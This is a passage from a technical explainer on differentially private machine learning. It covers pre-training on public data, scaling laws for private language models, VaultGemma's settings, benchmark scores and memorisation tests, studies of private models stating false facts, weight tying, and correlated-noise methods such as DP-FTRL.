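| None, ScatterNet with a small network | 63.7% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
| ImageNet, Wide-ResNet, all layers fine-tuned | 69.3% | 80.8% | 83.6% |
| Web images, large transformer, small network on top | 65.5% | 72.3% | 73.4% |

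Pre-training on everyday photographs improves results on the retinal images by 13 points at ε = 8, even though the two kinds of image look nothing alike, so the benefit doesn't come only from overlap between benchmarks. The gain is much smaller than on CIFAR-10, though, and the best published non-private result on the retinal task is 95.1%. On the chest X-rays at ε = 1, linear classifiers did better with ScatterNet features than with pre-trained ones. De and colleagues' techniques didn't transfer reliably either. A lot size of 4,096 helped in 80% of the X-ray experiments but not on the retinal set, which is about a sixth of the size, and extra altered copies of the images generally helped only with the X-rays.

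Supporters of pre-training can point to its usefulness. According to the University of Waterloo's *Gautam Kamath and colleagues receive runner-up 2026 Caspar Bowden PET Award* (2026), a paper on language models showed that private fine-tuning could come close to non-private performance and that larger models did better, and it led to deployments at Microsoft and elsewhere. Kamath co-wrote both that paper and the objection. Tramèr and Boneh also used public data, in the form of unlabelled ImageNet photographs, to reach 92.7% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2. Pre-training on public data is compatible with the objection if developers state which data the guarantee covers. A hospital that fine-tunes a web-trained model on patient notes can truthfully offer its patients a differential privacy guarantee, but that guarantee doesn't cover the people whose words are in the pre-training data.

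### Scaling laws for private language models

The first objection does not apply if the pre-training itself is private. Training a language model with billions of parameters is too expensive to repeat, so developers use scaling laws, which predict the loss from the model's size and the amount of training. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, worked out such laws for DP-SGD combined with Adam.

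Their central quantity is the noise-batch ratio σ/L, which is the standard deviation of the noise on the average gradient when the clipping norm C is 1. They assumed that a model's loss depends on the privacy budget and the lot size almost entirely through this ratio, because the added noise normally outweighs the randomness of sampling. This let them save compute by training with batches of 1,024 at 18 noise levels, using models of 4.5 to 778 million parameters, and then work out which lot sizes and values of ε would give the same ratio. They acknowledge that this method may understate the benefit of large lots.

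"Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models" measured compute as 6 × parameters × lot size × sequence length × steps. With compute fixed, a larger model requires smaller lots or fewer steps. In non-private training, lot size and steps are largely interchangeable, and developers use much of the compute for a bigger model. Larger lots have an added benefit in private training because they reduce the noise, so the best private model was typically at least ten times smaller than the best non-private model trained with the same compute, and its lots were much larger. Well-chosen settings needed 5 to 100 times less compute than baseline settings for similar quality and privacy.

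This is consistent with De and colleagues' success with larger networks, because they compared networks without holding computation fixed, whereas the scaling laws describe how to divide a limited amount of it. McKenna and colleagues also found that extra computation sometimes barely lowers the loss unless ε or the dataset grows too. Once lots are large enough, σ has to rise almost in proportion to L, so σ/L barely falls any further.

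### VaultGemma

Google used these laws to design VaultGemma, which it released in September 2025 as the largest open language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in the technical report *VaultGemma*, give its settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion |
| Protected unit | a sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Expected lot size | 517,989 |
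| Noise multiplier σ | 0.614 |
| Steps | 100,000 |
| Guarantee | ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The run's lots contained about 53 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in total, or four passes through a dataset of 13 trillion. By the formula above, processing them took about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters.

The large lots make the noise on the average gradient much smaller than in 2016. For the MNIST network with a single clip, this noise had a total length of about 1.8C. For VaultGemma it is (0.614C/517,989) × √10⁹ ≈ 0.04C, nearly fifty times shorter, although the model has 14,000 times as many parameters.

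With σ this low, the guarantee depends heavily on random sampling. An attacker who knew which step would have used a sequence could guess from that step alone whether the sequence was present, and be right 79% of the time. The program therefore used truncated Poisson sampling instead of shuffling. It processed each lot in 64 parts and, unlike the 2016 program, added a share of the noise to each part, so that the shares together equalled one full-size draw.

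The dataset would fill about 12.7 billion sequences, so δ is close to 1/N, which is less strict than the value below 1/N that Abadi and colleagues wanted. Repetition weakens the guarantee further, because Google sampled some documents up to seven times and the accounting treats each copy as a separate unit. By the group rule, seven copies of a sequence have a joint ε of 14 and a δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is a very weak formal guarantee.

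Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a newer model of the same size trained without privacy, and with GPT-2 1.5B from 2019. The scores are percentages:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (harder science questions) | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
| ARC-E (easier science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
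| PIQA (physical common sense) | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| SIQA (social common sense) | 46.16 | 49.28 | – |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

In Google's announcement *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) describe the model as comparable in usefulness to non-private models from about five years earlier. That is slightly generous, because GPT-2 scores higher on three of the six tests given to both models. VaultGemma's ARC-C score is barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, and a model that always answers "yes" gets about 62% on BoolQ. The largest loss is on TriviaQA, which tests memory for facts.

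Sinha and colleagues tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of the training text and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They counted exact matches and continuations within 10% of the original. Every non-private Gemma model reproduced some of its training text, but VaultGemma reproduced none that they could detect. This is reassuring about the repeated documents, where the formal guarantee is weak. The test covers only one kind of leak, though, because a model may reveal that a sequence was in its training data without being able to reproduce it.

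### Facts that private models fail to learn

A sequence-level guarantee limits what a model can learn from any single sequence, so rare facts should be hard for it to acquire. In September 2026, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that private models don't just omit such facts but state false ones. They asked models to write Wikipedia articles from a title, split each article into single claims and had another language model check the claims against the real article. The table gives the average percentage of supported claims:

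| Articles | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | VaultGemma | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, from after 2020 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 43.2 | 27.7 |
| Science, from after 2020 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Older articles chosen at random | 26.6 | 28.7 | 22.0 | 17.6 |

Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same data as VaultGemma but has twice as many parameters. On the science articles, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, which was trained before the articles were written. The automatic checker agreed only modestly with human judges about which claims had support. However, five graduate students who rated a sample of articles from a different model also found fewer supported claims after private training.

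Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 articles. On the AI articles, fine-tuning without privacy raised the score from 32.9 to 37.7. With privacy, the score was 33.8 at ε = 16 and 31.6 at ε = 8, slightly below that of the original model. They attribute the errors to the private models spreading their probability over more possible next words, which makes them more likely to choose wrong words.

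They also added invented facts to GPT-2's training text at different frequencies and trained for 15 epochs. Without noise, the pre-trained model learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per epoch, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none, even those that appeared 60 times. The invented facts made up only 580 sentences per epoch, which is far too few for large lots, so these thresholds probably don't apply to a run like VaultGemma's.

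VaultGemma's settings allow a rough estimate of how many sequences must contain a fact for its signal to match the noise. A sequence enters about four lots on average, so a fact that appears in k sequences adds at most 4kC along its own direction over the run. The noise in that direction builds up to 0.614 × √100,000 ≈ 194 times C, so the two are equal when k is about 50. The true number could be lower, because related facts share directions, or higher, because most of a 1,024-token sequence concerns something else. The estimate fits Google's description of the guarantee, in which Sinha and McKenna write that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that occurs in one sequence but can generally provide one that occurs in many.

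Another September 2026 study, *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings*, suggests that private language models may do better without the shared word matrix described earlier. El Mais, Chehab and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews at ε = 3. The model reached 78.4% with a shared matrix and 81.5% with two separate ones. A smaller version of GPT-2 gained 2.6 points, and the largest gain across three tasks was 4.7 points.

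Without privacy, sharing the matrix changed neither model's average accuracy over five runs nor its spread, to two decimal places. Networks that actually trained differently would be unlikely to match so exactly, so the non-private comparison may be faulty. VaultGemma shares its matrix, which has 295 million entries, nearly a third of the model. Separate matrices would have added another 295 million parameters and more computation at every step. El Mais and colleagues only fine-tuned two small models, so whether separate matrices would improve a model trained from scratch is unknown.

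### Noise that cancels across steps

The main change to the 2016 noise is to correlate it from one step to the next, which removes the need for random lots. This helps when a program can't choose who takes part, as when phones join training only while charging. In DP-FTRL, which Kairouz and colleagues proposed in 2021, the parameters depend on the running sum of all the gradients so far, so only the noise on that sum has to be small. With a fresh draw at each step, the sum after 1,024 steps has √1,024 = 32 times the noise of one draw. DP-FTRL instead adds noise to the totals of blocks of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 steps. Each gradient falls into 11 blocks, which raises the sensitivity to √11 C, but any running sum combines at most ten blocks. Its noise is therefore at most √11 × √10 ≈ 10.5 times that of one fresh draw, about a third of the noise from fresh draws at every step, for the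 same guarantee on an example that the program uses once. Matrix mechanisms generalise the idea by writing the running sums as a matrix A times the gradients G, splitting A into a product UV, and releasing U(VG + Z), where Z is independent noise. This is the same as adding the noise V⁻¹Z to the gradients, so that later draws cancel part of earlier ones. The designer chooses U and V to make the remaining error small.

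An example that returns in every epoch affects many of these totals, which raises the sensitivity again. Much current work concerns this case. *Beyond Square Roots* (2026) proposes a way to split the matrix that needs little memory over many epochs. Its experiments on CIFAR-100 also include DP-λCGD, an earlier method that uses correlated noise. Across five settings, DP-SGD scored 12.0% to 24.7% and DP-λCGD scored 12.1% to 26.4%. The margins of error overlap in every setting, so this comparison doesn't show a clear advantage for DP-λCGD's correlated noise.
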